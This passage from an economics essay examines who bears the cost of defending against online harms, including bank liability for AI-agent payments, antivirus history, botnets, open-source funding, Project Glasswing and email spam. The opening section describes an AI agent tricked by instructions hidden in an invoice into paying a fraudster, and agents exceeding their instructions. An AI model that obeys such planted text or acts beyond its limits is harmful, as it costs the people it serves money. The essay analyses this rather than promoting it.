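Britain has two routes to a refund, and neither clearly covers a payment that an AI agent was tricked into making. The first covers unauthorized payments, but a customer can consent to payments in advance, and the bank can argue that the agent's owner did so when she gave it its job. She can answer that she agreed to pay her suppliers, not whoever hid instructions in an invoice. The second is the 2024 rule, which applies when fraudsters "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer". The rule does not make clear whether it applies when they manipulate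 only the consumer's software.

American banks have begun to make customers liable for transactions made by their AI agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that from November 24 the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Section 15 of the agreement, quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), drawing on a report in Wired, adds that customers are liable even if the agent misreads its instructions or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise.

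Wells Fargo already applied a similar rule to people. Under its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), a customer who let a relative use her account was responsible for his transactions, including ones she "did not want or intend". But a relative is unlikely to empty an account because of instructions hidden in an invoice as white text on a white background.

Banks have tried to move liability through contracts before. When online banking was new, Bohm, Brown and Gladman argued in *Electronic Commerce* that banks were unfairly shifting the risk of fraud to customers. Some contracts made customers liable for any transaction the bank claimed was made with their password. Banks could not do that with checks, because a forged signature had no legal force in most countries.

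American banks cannot contract out of the 1978 law, which bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights. But one exception may help them. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave her card or code to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Courts would have to decide whether giving a login to software counts as giving it to a person, and whether a fraudster who hijacks the software counts as someone she gave it to.

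Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an AI agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable.

Several banks keep outside AI agents away from payments. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions, and that Bank of America is limiting their access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable. JPMorgan Chase has blocked agents that use customers' logins. These restrictions prevent some fraud, but they also protect the banks' income. American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers'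 idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for accidents with customers' money, and a New York enforcement attorney told the panel that AI providers should cover the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Bankers who object to liability for scams on other companies' platforms are now making a version of Calabresi's argument against AI developers. The argument is fairly good in the case of the invoice, because the developer can train and test an agent to ignore hidden instructions, while the customer and the bank cannot. But the bank could still notice that a long-standing supplier suddenly had a new account. If the bank's contract leaves the whole loss with the customer, neither the bank nor the developer has much financial reason to prevent it.

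Banks and merchants have paid for most of the defense against payment fraud because lawmakers, regulators and card networks made them liable for measurable losses. Shoppers have covered much of the cost through prices. These liability rules don't protect many Americans who are tricked into approving a payment themselves, Britons tricked into sending money abroad, or customers whose banks hold them responsible for their AI agents' actions. They also don't compensate people who spend an hour on the phone with a fraudster and hang up before paying, since those people have lost only time.

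## Antivirus and software security, 1987 to 2026

No law required anyone to compensate the owner of a computer damaged by a virus, so at first owners bought their own protection. Ginis and Klein's argument that owners pay to defend software fits this early period fairly well. It fits later years less well, because much of the harm from an infected computer falls on strangers, and a lot of important software has no owner who earns money from it.

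### From subscriptions to free products

John McAfee founded one of the first antivirus companies in 1987. He posted his program on electronic bulletin boards, free to home users, and charged businesses for licenses. Antivirus programs looked for signatures, short sequences of code found in known viruses. Because new viruses kept appearing, a list of signatures soon lost most of its value, so companies such as Symantec, the maker of Norton AntiVirus, could charge for updates every year.

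Sellers could stop sending updates to anyone who stopped paying, so free riding was not a problem. But many people let their protection lapse, often when the trial version on a new PC ran out. In 2013 Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report estimated that about a quarter of PCs had no up-to-date antivirus software, and that those PCs were more than five times as likely to be infected. Part of that gap probably comes from other habits of people who ignore renewal notices.

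In the early 2000s the Czech companies AVG and Avast began giving away basic versions of their antivirus programs. A few users upgraded to a paid product, and other companies paid to reach the rest. Google, for example, paid Avast to offer the Chrome browser to people installing the antivirus program. If 3 users in 100 pay $40 a year, a company collects $120 from them. If it earns 30 cents from each of the other 97, it collects about $29 more at almost no extra cost.

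Avast also sold its users' browsing records. The FTC alleged in 2024 that its antivirus software and browser extensions had collected the web pages people visited, and that its subsidiary Jumpshot had sold this information to more than 100 other companies. Avast had promised users that its software would block third-party tracking. According to WilmerHale's *FTC's Enforcement Action Against Avast Signals Increased Focus on Consumer Web Data* (2024), Avast's privacy policy did not tell users before 2018 that their browsing data might go to third parties other than law enforcement and service providers. Avast said on its web forum that it combined users' data so that nobody could trace it to a person, but the FTC alleged that Jumpshot had received data that was not combined.

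Avast settled with the FTC under a final order in June 2024 that required it to pay $16.5 million, delete the data it had given Jumpshot, and stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. The FTC started emailing affected users in February 2025, according to Hunton, about five years after Avast had closed Jumpshot. The payment came to about 16 cents for each of the 100 million devices Jumpshot had advertised data from. Unlike people who buy a subscription, users of Avast's free version could not have worked out what they were giving up in exchange, which included some of the privacy they had installed the software to protect.

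### Why Microsoft came to pay

In 2001 and 2003 several worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. Customers blamed Windows and called Microsoft for help. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft employees to put security ahead of new features.

Microsoft first tried to sell protection separately. Windows Live OneCare, released in 2006, cost about $50 a year for up to three PCs, and few people bought it. In 2008 Microsoft announced that it would replace OneCare with a free product, partly to reach people who could not or would not pay. It released that product in 2009, and Windows has included an antivirus program since Windows 8 in 2012.

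Bundling antivirus software with Windows works for Microsoft because the cost per computer is so low. If keeping the program up to date costs $100 million a year and a billion computers run Windows, Microsoft spends 10 cents per computer each year. That is worthwhile if the program saves more than 10 cents per computer in support calls and in customers who would otherwise leave. Microsoft can also sell more advanced security tools to businesses. An independent company has to persuade each customer to pay for a subscription, and it gains nothing when Windows gets a better reputation.

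Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, complained to competition authorities in 2016 and 2017 that Microsoft was using Windows to push out rival products, and withdrew its complaints after Microsoft agreed to changes. Microsoft's program already turned itself off when another antivirus program was running, but including a decent free product in the operating system still makes it harder for other companies to charge for a better one.

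Buyers of Windows now pay for antivirus protection in the price of a PC. Microsoft's 2009 program was officially unavailable to people with pirated copies of Windows.

### Cleaning up other people's computers

Criminals can link thousands of infected computers into a botnet and use them to send spam, knock websites offline or attack other machines. If an infected PC sends 10,000 junk messages a day, 1,000 of them get past filters, and each takes a recipient two seconds to deal with, that PC wastes more than half an hour of other people's time every day. Its owner may notice only that it seems a bit slow, and so has little reason to spend an afternoon or $80 fixing it.

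Internet providers are arguably the cheapest cost avoiders because they can match suspicious traffic to a customer's account, but cleaning up is still expensive for them. If a provider makes a $60 profit a year from a household and each support call costs $20, three calls about a virus use up the year's profit, and most of the benefit goes to people on other networks. Providers do have one incentive of their own, since other networks may refuse mail from a provider whose customers send too much spam.

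Governments therefore subsidized some of the work. Germany's Botfrei center, which opened in 2010 with government money, gave people advice and cleaning tools after their providers warned them. Australia had a voluntary code for providers. In the Netherlands, nine internet providers and two other organizations created AbuseHUB to collect and pass on reports of infected machines, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs paid part of the development cost. The ministry also commissioned *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016), which compared infections on AbuseHUB members' networks with those elsewhere.

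Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, is the best test of these schemes. Microsoft had released a patch in October, but about 30 percent of Windows machines still lacked it in January 2009, according to an estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. Millions of computers with counterfeit copies of Windows could not get the patch.

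Each day, a formula in the worm's code generated 250 new web addresses, which infected machines checked for instructions from the worm's author. Researchers worked out the formula, and a group of companies, universities and volunteers began registering the addresses first, so that the machines reached harmless servers. At $7 an address, this would have cost about $640,000 a year, but ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees, and most registration companies also charged nothing. An earlier effort against another botnet had collapsed because of the cost.

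In early 2009 Conficker's author released a version of the worm that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. Registering them all at $7 each would have cost $350,000 a day. The Conficker Working Group, the alliance fighting the worm, had less than three weeks to persuade the organizations that manage those domains to block the addresses, and most agreed. The defense was close to a weakest-link problem, because even a few missed addresses could let the new version through. In March the group overlooked two, and more machines picked it up through them.

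Microsoft, Symantec and other companies assigned staff to the effort, but many members had other full-time jobs and worked on it at night and on weekends. Several countries' police forces joined the mailing lists without formally contributing. The group largely kept the author from using the botnet, but it regarded its failure to clean up the infected machines as its biggest shortcoming. Later efforts also focused on cutting botnets off from their controllers, as Microsoft did in 2011 with Rustock, a major source of spam.

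Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). The study compared how fast infections declined in different countries and found no visible effect of national anti-botnet centers. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries.

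Conficker may be an unfair test, because the worm's author had lost control of it by the time most of the centers opened, and a provider could reasonably give priority to malware that was still doing damage. But The Register (2015) reports that about 284,000 of those million machines also carried GameOver Zeus, which criminals had used to steal from bank accounts. An owner who ignores one infection evidently tends to miss others.

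Software companies and volunteers funded the effort to contain Conficker because they had customers, networks or professional reputations to protect. Nobody had as strong a reason to fix the million PCs whose owners did nothing.

### Rivals who share their samples

Competing antivirus companies have exchanged samples of new viruses since around 1990. If ten companies each found a different tenth of the new malware, each could protect its customers against only that tenth on its own, but against all of it if they pooled their samples. The companies can still compete on price, speed and how often they raise false alarms.

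The pool is a club good, because the members can refuse to share with a company that contributes nothing. VirusTotal, which Google has owned since 2012, is a large exchange of this kind. Anyone can upload a suspicious file to its website and see the results from dozens of antivirus scanners, and the antivirus companies receive new samples in return.

By 2016 some newer security companies were receiving other companies' verdicts through VirusTotal without adding scanners of their own. Such a company could see that 40 scanners had flagged a file as malicious and block it for its customers without analyzing it. VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* (May 2016) that scanning companies would have to add their scanner to its public site to receive antivirus results through its automated service. New scanners would also need certification or an independent review that followed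 the guidelines of AMTSO, the industry's testing organization.

VirusTotal named no offenders, but sources told Reuters that Palo Alto Networks was taking results without contributing, according to Silicon UK. Palo Alto Networks (2016) replied that the change had no effect on its customers, because it did not rely on VirusTotal for verdicts and could still get the files. The penalty was therefore fairly mild, but CrowdStrike and Invincea, two companies that detected malware with machine learning, had still added their scanners by the end of August (VirusTotal, 2016). SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars* reports that at least four of the newer companies joined AMTSO.

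SecurityWeek also reports that the rule had looked like an attempt by the older antivirus companies to shut out newcomers. The older companies did benefit from it, but newcomers could get in by contributing, and several did. An open list of spam senders cannot enforce a rule like this.

Antivirus companies contribute malware samples and scanning software to a shared pool because each gets back more than it puts in. Computers without antivirus software benefit little from the pool.

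### Code that many use and few fund

Anyone may copy and use open-source software for free, which makes it a public good. Banks, phone companies and governments build their systems from it. OpenSSL, for example, encrypts connections between browsers and a large share of the world's websites.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL called Heartbleed. A computer on a secure connection could check that the line was still open by sending a short message, which the other computer would send back. An attacker could send a one-letter message and claim it was 64,000 letters long. The server would send back that letter along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include passwords or the keys that protected the site. The flaw had been in the code for two years. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and typically received about $2,000 a year in donations.

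Within three weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, for a total of roughly $4 million. Each company had enough at stake to justify funding OpenSSL alone for decades, but until Heartbleed each could assume that somebody else was doing it. Olson's theory implies that a dozen large companies should be able to organize fairly easily, and they did so once the danger was public.

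The CVE program gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a bank, its antivirus company and the software's developer can be sure they are discussing the same one. A nonprofit called MITRE has run it since 1999 with US government funding, while hundreds of organizations assign numbers at their own expense. The security industry has large revenues and uses the numbers every day, but for 25 years it let one government agency pay MITRE to run the program. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day, and the government extended it for 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the program's board announced a foundation to find other sources of money, and Europe had been building its own database.

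*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery that AI coding tools create more work for maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, while many projects lack reliable funding. *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sets out a commitment by large companies to help pay for the public sites from which developers download open-source components. The foundation considers existing funding inadequate because infrastructure and security costs are rising, according to *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026).

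### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which has prompted calls for a similar project to protect human minds, began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave its partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

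Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations. The donations were $2.5 million for two open-source security programs, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since they are spent on its own product at prices it sets. They also introduce large companies to a model they may later pay to use. The $4 million is about what the Heartbleed fund raised and would pay 20 engineers $200,000 each for one year.

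In June the project added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had merged the project with a program that vets security professionals, creating three levels of access.

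The model found flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. By May, it had found 6,202 flaws in open-source projects that it rated as serious, according to an update from Anthropic. The company had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In the same update, Anthropic said that businesses using one of its publicly available models had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The company attributed much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

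The comparison is rough, because the 2,100 were flaws of any severity and maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for producing a fix. Mozilla's experience suggests that paid staff matter more than ownership. Firefox is open source, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla employs its own engineers, largely with money that Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

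By November 2, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The company's public ledger marked 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to a review by the security company VulnCheck, described in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in about two months, while the number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670.

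Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects. The 629 include fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, so this count is probably the better measure of how much code is safer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives Anthropic's September count as 421, so by this measure maintainers fixed about 200 flaws in the next two months. Only 12 percent of the reported flaws have been fixed.

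VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also argues that criminals have exploited only two of the 442 numbered flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because a flaw repaired in time never gets exploited. VulnCheck's complaint about who checks the reports is stronger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without independent review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the projects' maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

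In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic offered projects free scans and acknowledged that it could not check findings as quickly as its models produced them. A free scan is less useful to a volunteer if each report takes an hour to assess. At that rate, Stenberg's 45 reports would take more than a working week.

Other AI tools are adding to the workload. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. It lists at least five new industry efforts to repair open-source code, and a US government program to coordinate reports and fixes. IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion to one of the industry efforts, Lightwell, which focuses on the versions of open-source software that Red Hat's business customers use. Chainguard,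 a software security company, said banks had told it that AI was finding flaws they were not equipped to fix.

In Akrites' open letter of June 2026, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, signatories including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised engineers and money for critical open-source code. They also said they would act as "maintainer of last resort" for packages that nobody looks after. If they keep that promise, they will be repairing code for competitors and strangers as well as for themselves.

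### What owners paid for

Ginis and Klein are right that companies will pay to defend software, but owning it is only part of the reason. Microsoft pays for antivirus protection on computers that belong to other people because infections make Windows less valuable. Companies have no rights to OpenSSL that would let them charge for it, yet they contributed after Heartbleed because their own systems depended on it. By contrast, many PC owners did not clean up infections that mostly harmed others. The companies that paid had a loss they could see and a product or system they needed to keep working.

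Funders also paid more readily for finding flaws than for fixing them. Anthropic could provide large-scale searching with a product it already had, but each repair needed someone who understood that program. Human attention has no equivalent of a software maintainer, since nobody can rewrite a user's habits and send out an update. The closest is the company that runs the feed, which can change its own code but may earn less if it does.

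Computer users got antivirus protection by buying subscriptions, paying for Windows or giving up their browsing records. Technology companies paid for shared defenses when a worm or a flaw threatened their business, governments funded advice centers and the CVE list, and volunteers did much of the repair work. These arrangements left out computers whose owners ignored infections, people running pirated copies of Windows, and small open-source projects that received more reports than anyone had time to read.

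## Email spam, 1994 to 2026

In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services by posting one message to thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a network older than the web. Their internet provider cut them off because so many readers complained, but Canter and Siegel said the advertisement had earned them about $100,000. Advertisers soon did the same by email.

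The sender of a letter pays for its delivery by buying a stamp, but an email sender pays only for his own connection, and the recipient's provider pays to receive, store and sort the message. Email also began without any way to verify senders' identities, so providers could not tell whom to charge. Stop Junk Mail, a British campaign site, says that paper junk mail needs a response rate of roughly 2 percent, while one reply in a million can be enough for a spammer, so spammers have no reason to limit whom they email.

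### Blocklists

The simplest defense is to refuse mail from computers known to send spam. Spamhaus, which Steve Linford founded in 1998, publishes lists of these computers' internet addresses. When a computer tries to deliver a message, the receiving server checks its address against the lists and, if it finds a match, refuses the message without storing or reading it.

Spamhaus lets small mail servers use its lists for free and charges large commercial users, so the companies that handle the most mail pay for most of the work. It has also faced retaliation that would otherwise fall on thousands of separate servers. An Illinois marketing company, e360 Insight, sued over its listing and won $11.7 million in 2006, after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. Appeals lasted until 2011 and reduced the award to $3. In 2013 attackers flooded the Spamhaus website with traffic in one of the largest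 such attacks up to then.

Blocklists can hurt bystanders. If a bookshop shares a mail server with a spammer, its order confirmations may bounce. This gives hosting companies a reason to expel spammers, but the shop loses orders. Spammers also learned to send through botnets of infected home computers, which gave them a constant supply of IP addresses that were not yet on any blocklist.

### Filters and the people who train them

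A filter examines the message itself. One early method, which the programmer Paul Graham popularized in 2002, compares how often each word appears in known spam and in genuine mail. If "refinance" is 40 times as common in spam, "meeting" is 20 times as common in genuine mail, and half of all mail is spam, a message containing both words has odds of 40 to 20, or 2 to 1, of being spam. Because losing a genuine message can be so harmful, a sensible filter would probably deliver this one and divert only messages at least 99 percent likely to be spam.

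Later filters use many more signals, such as the sender's history, but they still learn from examples, many of which come from users who report spam. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) used data from Yahoo, where both economists had worked, and reported that only 6 percent of users had ever marked a message as spam. The other 94 percent were free riding. The filter could still work because it needs few reports. If a spammer sends a million copies of a message, 60,000 of them reach people who sometimes report spam. If one in a hundred of those people does so in the first hour, the filter has 600 reports with which to protect everyone who has not yet opened the message.

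Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) describes how spammers attacked each part of this system. They misspelled words that filters looked for and used software to vote that their own messages were "not spam". In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, 63 percent of "not spam" votes came from accounts that had never reported any spam. Spammers also opened free accounts to send from. In 2011 Yahoo received 2.5 million sign-ups a day and shut down a quarter of the new accounts immediately and another quarter within a week.

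Providers tried to block automated sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that require users to read distorted letters. Some spammers relayed the puzzles to visitors of pornography sites, who solved them in exchange for a free picture. Others hired workers to solve them, and the advertised pay fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009. Meanwhile the puzzles became so hard that many genuine users struggled with them.

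Yahoo spent about 10 cents per user a year defending its mail service. Webmail companies recover such expenses mainly through advertising, and until 2017 Google scanned the text of Gmail messages to choose which ads to show.

### A hundred dollars of harm for every dollar earned

Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers about $20 billion a year. According to Stop Junk Mail, which reconstructed the calculation, they started with 90 billion spam messages a day and assumed that 1.2 percent reached an inbox, or about 394 billion a year. Deleting them at five seconds each takes 547.5 million hours, worth just under $14 billion at a wage of $25 an hour. They added $6.5 billion for anti-spam software, the staff who run it and extra servers.

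To estimate what spammers earned, Rao and Reiley relied on computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. One group altered 345 million drug advertisements that a botnet was sending, to count the responses. Blocklists stopped three-quarters of them. The remaining 82 million led to 28 attempted purchases, or about one for every three million delivered.

In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated sales at shops advertised by spam by placing orders themselves. Many of the shops numbered their orders in sequence. If a researcher's first order is number 10,400 and another a week later is number 11,100, the shop has taken about 700 orders in between, though some of those customers' cards will have been declined. From evidence like this, Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide.

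Spam cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) reports two comparisons. Driving a car costs other people about 5 cents per mile and brings in 60 cents of revenue, a ratio of about 1 to 12. Car theft costs society around $10 billion and earns thieves around $1 billion, a ratio of 10 to 1. On these figures, spam cost others about ten times as much as car theft for each dollar earned.

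The comparison with car theft is shaky. In the May draft of the same article, Reiley and Rao (2012) put spam's ratio of cost to gain at only three times that of car theft, which implies that theft costs about $33 for each dollar a thief gains. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), puts spammers' revenue at $300 million, which would lower spam's ratio to about 67 to 1.

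Gans also doubted the five-second estimate. The people he asked thought one second was closer, which would cut the cost to users to $2.8 billion and the total to a little over $9 billion. He added that part of the technology spending is income for security companies, so it is hard to know how much of it is a real cost. This objection is only partly right, because the engineers who write spam filters could be making something else instead.

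Stop Junk Mail called the estimate "junk research". It said the calculation seems to charge Americans for deleting the whole world's spam. Even then, it said, each American internet user would get 4.4 messages a day and spend 22 seconds on them, at a cost of 15 cents, and it is silly to suppose that people would otherwise have spent those seconds earning money. The first objection is serious. The second is weaker because time can be valuable outside work, though an hour of leisure is probably worth less than $25 to most people. The estimate also omits the cost of genuine messages that filters hide.

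Even if each spam message took one second to delete and spam earned $300 million, it would still cost others about $31 for each dollar it earned. The exact ratio is unreliable, but only much larger errors would make spam look like ordinary advertising.

Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) objected on different grounds. They argued that some people want spam, and that commercial spam should count as advertising if it is neither deceptive nor malicious. They proposed an open channel that would carry it unfiltered to anyone who wanted it, which would give spammers less reason to evade everyone else's filters. The channel might attract some sellers of cheap pills, but a fraudster would gain little from writing only to people who had asked for advertisements.

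Rao and Reiley argued that without filters, people would receive a hundred times as much spam and lose more than $1 trillion a year. They acknowledged that nobody should take the figure literally, because people would give up on email first. Gans took this to mean that the billions spent each year are the price of a system in which strangers can write to anyone, and he wondered whether that price was worth paying.

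### Why filtering favored large providers

Rao and Reiley also thought spam had helped concentrate the email business. The combined market share of the three largest webmail companies, Yahoo, Microsoft and Google, rose from 55 percent to nearly 85 percent. If a good anti-spam team costs $30 million a year, a provider with 300 million users pays 10 cents per user, while one with 100,000 users would have to pay $300. The large provider also sees each new spam campaign sooner and in more copies, so its filter learns faster.

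Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, likewise suggested that Google and Microsoft might be the long-term winners from spam, as people moved to webmail services that protected them well. People also had other reasons to move, such as the free storage Gmail offered when it opened in 2004, which was far more than its rivals gave.

Free-riding kept car insurers from subsidizing LoJack, but most of the benefit of a good spam filter went to the provider's own customers. Good filters also attracted more customers, so the big companies had good reason to spend money on them. But the same filters tend to treat mail from unfamiliar servers as suspicious. A small company or club that runs its own mail server can follow all the rules and still find its messages in Gmail's junk folder, so it may decide to pay Google or Microsoft to handle its mail.

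### The Rustock takedown

Filtering leaves the spammer free to try again. In 2011 Microsoft instead went after a source of the spam, the Rustock botnet. This network of more than a million infected computers could send 30 billion messages a day, most of them advertising drugs. Microsoft had reason to act because the infected computers ran Windows and because Hotmail, its email service, had to filter what they sent.

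Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) lists the company's partners as the drug company Pfizer, the security company FireEye and experts at the University of Washington. They located the servers that controlled the Rustock botnet and told a federal court how dangerous it was. On March 16, according to Krebs on Security (2011), two US marshals, two forensics experts and a Microsoft lawyer arrived at a hosting company in Kansas City with papers that let them take its hard drives. Microsoft and its partners seized servers in several other places at about the same time, including the Netherlands.

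Microsoft based its lawsuit partly on the spammers' misuse of its trademarks. Pfizer had a similar interest because spammers sold counterfeits of its drug Viagra. Both companies could go to court because the spam infringed their brands, but the millions of people who received it had no comparable claim.

Global spam fell by 33.6 percent between March 15 and 17, 2011, with the takedown of the Rustock botnet, according to Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011). Other botnets, led by Bagle, soon sent more, and eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reports that spam for March as a whole was only slightly lower. A year later, the security company Commtouch counted 94 billion spam messages a day, down from about 150 billion just before the takedown (CircleID, 2012). The Rustock takedown alone cannot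 explain that drop, and Commtouch also credited other takedowns and more prosecutions of spammers and the businesses they advertised.

### The banks behind the sales

Spammers who sell goods need to take card payments. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) describes how researchers bought goods from shops advertised in spam and found that only 13 banks processed the payments. Three of those banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled 95 percent of the trade. A spammer could replace a web address for less than a dollar, but opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and a bank that closed an old one often kept a deposit, which could exceed $1 million.

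Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security in 2012 that companies could use this weakness without a judge or the police. A company buys something from a shop that counterfeits its brand, and the card record identifies the shop's bank. The company then complains to Visa or Mastercard, whose rules forbid banks to serve such shops.

A later study followed what happened after the shops' merchant accounts stopped working. When a brand owner had complained, the shop's next sale went through the same bank in about a tenth of cases, compared with more than a third when nobody had complained. Sellers of pirated software suffered most, and several shut down. The pharmacies were more resilient. Some began asking new customers for a scan of their driver's license to keep out undercover buyers, but one spammer complained that his customers canceled their orders when they found out about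 this.

This defense was cheap, and it targeted the point where spammers collected payment, which they could not easily avoid. But it relied on complaints from trademark owners, who had no reason to complain about a seller who invented his own brand of herbal pill. Virus Bulletin also pointed out that much spam does not sell goods at all.

Rao and Reiley recommended putting more pressure on banks. They also relayed a colleague's suggestion to "spam the spammers" by placing many fake orders with their shops, which would sometimes overwhelm an innocent merchant by mistake. Gans had proposed something similar to Yahoo and Google, and learned that it would count as an attack under American law.

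### Filters or arrests

Ross Anderson and seven colleagues compared the costs of many kinds of online crime in 2012, at the request of Britain's Ministry of Defence. The botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. If the rest of the spam was equally profitable, spammers made about $8 million in total, and preventing it cost more than 120 times as much. Grum, a botnet that police and researchers shut down in 2012, earned nearly $3 million a year and sent almost 20 percent of the world's spam, according to MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016).

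Anderson and colleagues concluded that society should spend less on antivirus software, firewalls and other preparation, and much more on catching criminals. They estimated that the world spent about $400 million a year on policing online crime and $3.4 billion on antivirus software alone.

Comparing the cost of defense with spammers' income can mislead, because spammers earn so little partly because of the filters. A company that stopped filtering would lose its customers long before the police caught anyone. The case for moving money toward arrests is stronger than the case for cutting filters, but free-riding is again a problem. A provider that spends 10 cents per user on a filter protects its own users, but if British taxpayers fund a year-long investigation into a Russian spammer, email users everywhere benefit. The investigation may also fail, since Anderson and colleagues complained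 that Russia had not cooperated enough.

Most of the team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and reached broadly the same conclusions. New types of computer crime cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, and defending against the infrastructure behind them cost tens of dollars. The team's post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, reported that sales of counterfeit drugs had fallen. Clayton, a member of the team, wrote in *Plus Ça Change* (2019) that criminals still did not expect to be caught and were mainly right.

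### What American law did

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003. It bans false sender details and misleading subject lines, and requires commercial senders to include a postal address and honor opt-out requests within ten business days. Companies can still email people without their consent. The law also overrode most state spam laws, including one in California that would have required consent in advance.

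People who receive illegal recorded phone calls can sue the caller, but under the CAN-SPAM Act only the government and internet providers can sue spammers. Facebook used the act in 2009 to win a $711 million judgment against Sanford Wallace, a well-known spammer. It had little chance of collecting because Wallace, who later went to prison, had already filed for bankruptcy.

Congress asked the FTC to consider a do-not-email list like the one for telemarketing. The FTC advised against it in 2004 because spammers could use the list as a directory of working addresses.

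### Why charging senders failed

Spam burdens its receivers, so the obvious remedy is to charge senders, as Anderson and de Palma's model of junk mail suggests. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making senders spend computing time instead of money. In Hashcash, a later version by Adam Back, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address with different numbers and puts each combination through a standard formula until the result starts with 20 zeros in binary. This takes about a million guesses on average, and the receiver can check the answer with a single calculation.

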